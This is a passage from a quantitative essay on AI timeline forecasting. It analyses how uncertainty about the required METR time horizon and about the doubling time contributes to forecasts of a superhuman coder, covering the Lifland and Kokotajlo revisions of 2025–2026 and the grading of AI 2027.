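If $V$ is constant but unknown, it is part of the threshold. Lifland treated it that way when he converted six months of real work into ten years of METR's tasks. The conversion accounts for about 56% of the variance in his threshold, and therefore about 17% of the variance in the date. If he had known the conversion exactly, the threshold's share of the variance in the date would have fallen from 30% to about 16%.

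If $V$ is growing, AI improves more slowly at real work than on METR's tasks, and the error is in the trend. For example, if the measured horizon doubles every 3.6 months and $V$ doubles every year, the horizon on real work doubles every 5.1 months. Naam estimates that the gap at OpenAI is now a factor of 33. With that gap, AI would need 7.1 more doublings to reach a threshold of one month of real work. This would take 26 months if the gap stayed constant and 37 months if it widened at the assumed rate. With no gap, AI would reach the threshold in 7.4 months.

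METR's 2025 evidence mostly supported a constant gap. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AIs did worse on the messier tasks, but the trends on messy and tidy tasks were similar, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. Their SWE-bench Verified results fit this account less well, because the horizon on that benchmark doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected part of this difference came from the benchmark's human times, which underestimated how long the easiest fixes take a contractor.

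There is also reason to expect the gap to widen. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI also suggest a widening gap, but its size depends heavily on which models are compared. The gap is a factor of 33 for the same models, but two doublings larger, a factor of 133, between OpenAI's internal horizon and an estimate for the best AI available on September 1.

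Uncertainty about external validity is therefore partly uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold is only a few doublings away on METR's scale, the gap between benchmark and real-world performance has little time to widen, so most of the doubt is about its present size. The rate of widening may matter more than anything else when the threshold is distant.

### The revisions of May 2025 and April 2026

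When Lifland revised his model in May 2025, his median date for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, worth about 13 months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. He listed no change to the required horizon, so the whole 18-month delay came from the trend.

The April 2026 update is more useful because Kokotajlo revised both inputs at once. He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three work-years to one. His median forecast moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed, but the formula gives an estimate.

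Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the update, had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, so a horizon of three work-years was 12.3 doublings away and one of one work-year was 10.7. Shortening the doubling time by 1.5 months first brings the crossing forward by $12.3 \times 1.5 = 18.5$ months, and then lowering the threshold from three work-years to one brings it forward by another 6.3. In the opposite order, the threshold accounts for 8.7 months and the doubling time for 16.1. The order matters because each doubling removed saves more time when doublings are slow. The total is 25 months either way, and the doubling time accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of it.

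The formula overestimates the actual change by more than half a year. In Kokotajlo's model, the trend steepens over time, which shortens the wait and shrinks both effects. The update also made smaller changes to other inputs.

In the same update, Lifland cut his doubling time by only one month, from 5.5 to 4.5, and the update lists no change to his threshold. Yet his median also moved about a year and a half earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030. His threshold of 125 work-years was 17.7 doublings away, so the formula predicts a change of 17.7 months. The close match is partly luck, because his model isn't a straight line either. Kokotajlo corrected his pace by more and also lowered his threshold, but Lifland's date moved as much as Kokotajlo's because Lifland's threshold was so much farther away.

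### How AI 2027 has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, measuring how fast each quantity progressed relative to its predicted pace. Overall, progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% to 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 to 32 months, a delay of 7 to 11 months. The difference between Lifland's and Jurkovic's median thresholds amounted to 28 months at their assumed doubling time. Over this part of the forecast, the error in the trend has been smaller than the disagreement about the threshold, although the trend error has had less than two years to accumulate.

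The separate grades reflect errors in both pace and starting level. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, so progress was slower than predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Coding uplift was behind mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its early-2025 level. That error in the starting level would have delayed the crossing even if uplift had grown exactly as predicted.

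The grade for METR's 80% horizon depends on the comparison curve. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model with the scenario's timing, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The grade of 1.04 supports the assumed doubling time. None of these grades tests the horizon required for a superhuman coder, because nobody has built one for METR to measure.

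### The move to 2027 in November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a bigger revision five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, so the milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

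News about the trend was the main cause. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

A faster but constant pace can't explain the whole revision. In November, Kokotajlo's August median was about 25 months away. Dividing that by 1.7 gives 15 months, or February 2028, but this overstates the effect of the faster pace because his August forecast already included some speed-up. The rest of the revision must come from expecting further acceleration or from concluding that AI is closer to the milestone than he had thought.

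The pace of progress and AI's current level both affected the forecast. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories from their model in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In these histories, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. AI's research taste was usually already high, matching a typical human researcher's by September in the median case. Selecting histories by their pace therefore also selected a higher current level, which leaves less distance to cover. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the dates became later.

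Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date came from extending Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and one of the earliest came from extending AI's recent progress in research taste in a straight line. These methods start from much the same evidence, but their results differ by about a year. They also couldn't determine why their model's predictions had differed so much from what happened, and called that analysis highly preliminary.

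The news may have made the future doubling time more uncertain, even though it made the recent pace clearer. METR's range for the speed-up was still wide, and Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly. She also points out that a faster company uses up its easier ideas sooner, so AI has to speed up its researchers more and more just to sustain the new pace. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer the 25% or 50% column over the 10.5% column in the table of shares above.

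### When the errors are related

The variance split assumes that learning the true threshold would tell the forecaster nothing about the doubling time. If the two errors have a correlation $\rho$, the cross term no longer vanishes:

$$\text{Var}(T) \approx D^2\sigma_N^2 + N^2\sigma_D^2 + 2\rho\,D N \sigma_N \sigma_D$$

For Lifland's 2025 inputs, a correlation of 0.5 between the threshold and trend errors would raise the standard deviation from 44 months to 53, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 32. This change in variance comes from both sources together, so a statement such as "the threshold causes 30% of the error" would no longer have a clear meaning.

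Kokotajlo's April revision suggests a positive correlation between the required horizon and the doubling time. He lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him, and its results were also among his reasons for shortening the doubling time. If Opus 4.6 turned out to be less useful than it seemed, he would have reason to reverse both changes, and each reversal would make the forecast date later.

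METR's choice of tasks can similarly link errors in the current level to errors in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that most errors in the level are common to all models, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, and such errors don't change the doubling time. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with its larger set of tasks, the horizons of some older models fell and those of some newer ones rose, mostly within the old intervals. This raised the estimate of the current level and shortened the estimated doubling time. If the new tasks suit recent models unusually well, the errors in both estimates make the forecast too early.

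Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this kind of dependence in their second method. They sampled the sizes of the gaps between benchmarks and real work with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one gap proves hard to close, the others probably will too.

### When the trend curves

If doubling times change as AI improves, how far an error in the threshold shifts the forecast date depends on the doubling time when AI reaches the threshold, which may be very different from today's. At Lifland's median threshold, the doubling time would be about 26 days under AI 2027's rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and about 20 months if each doubling took 10% more time.

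Using those figures in the threshold term, and adjusting the trend term in the same way, gives the following split for Lifland's inputs.

| Each doubling takes | From the threshold | From the initial doubling time | Threshold's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 5 months | 18 months | 6% |
| The same time | 24 months | 37 months | 30% |
| 10% more time | 109 months | 84 months | 63% |

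Lifland didn't know which row applied, which adds to the uncertainty about the trend. If we average the rows' variances using his probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, then add the variance between the three central dates, the threshold, the initial doubling time and the shape of the curve each account for roughly a third of the total variance. The approximation is crude for intervals this wide, but it suggests that the two trend-related sources together still contributed more uncertainty than the threshold in 2025.

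About two-thirds of that total variance comes from the case in which progress slows. Lifland gave this case only a 10% chance, but its very late dates dominate the average. Someone who mainly wants to know how early the crossing might come can leave it out. The initial doubling time then accounts for 57% of the variance, the shape of the curve for 22% and the threshold for 21%.
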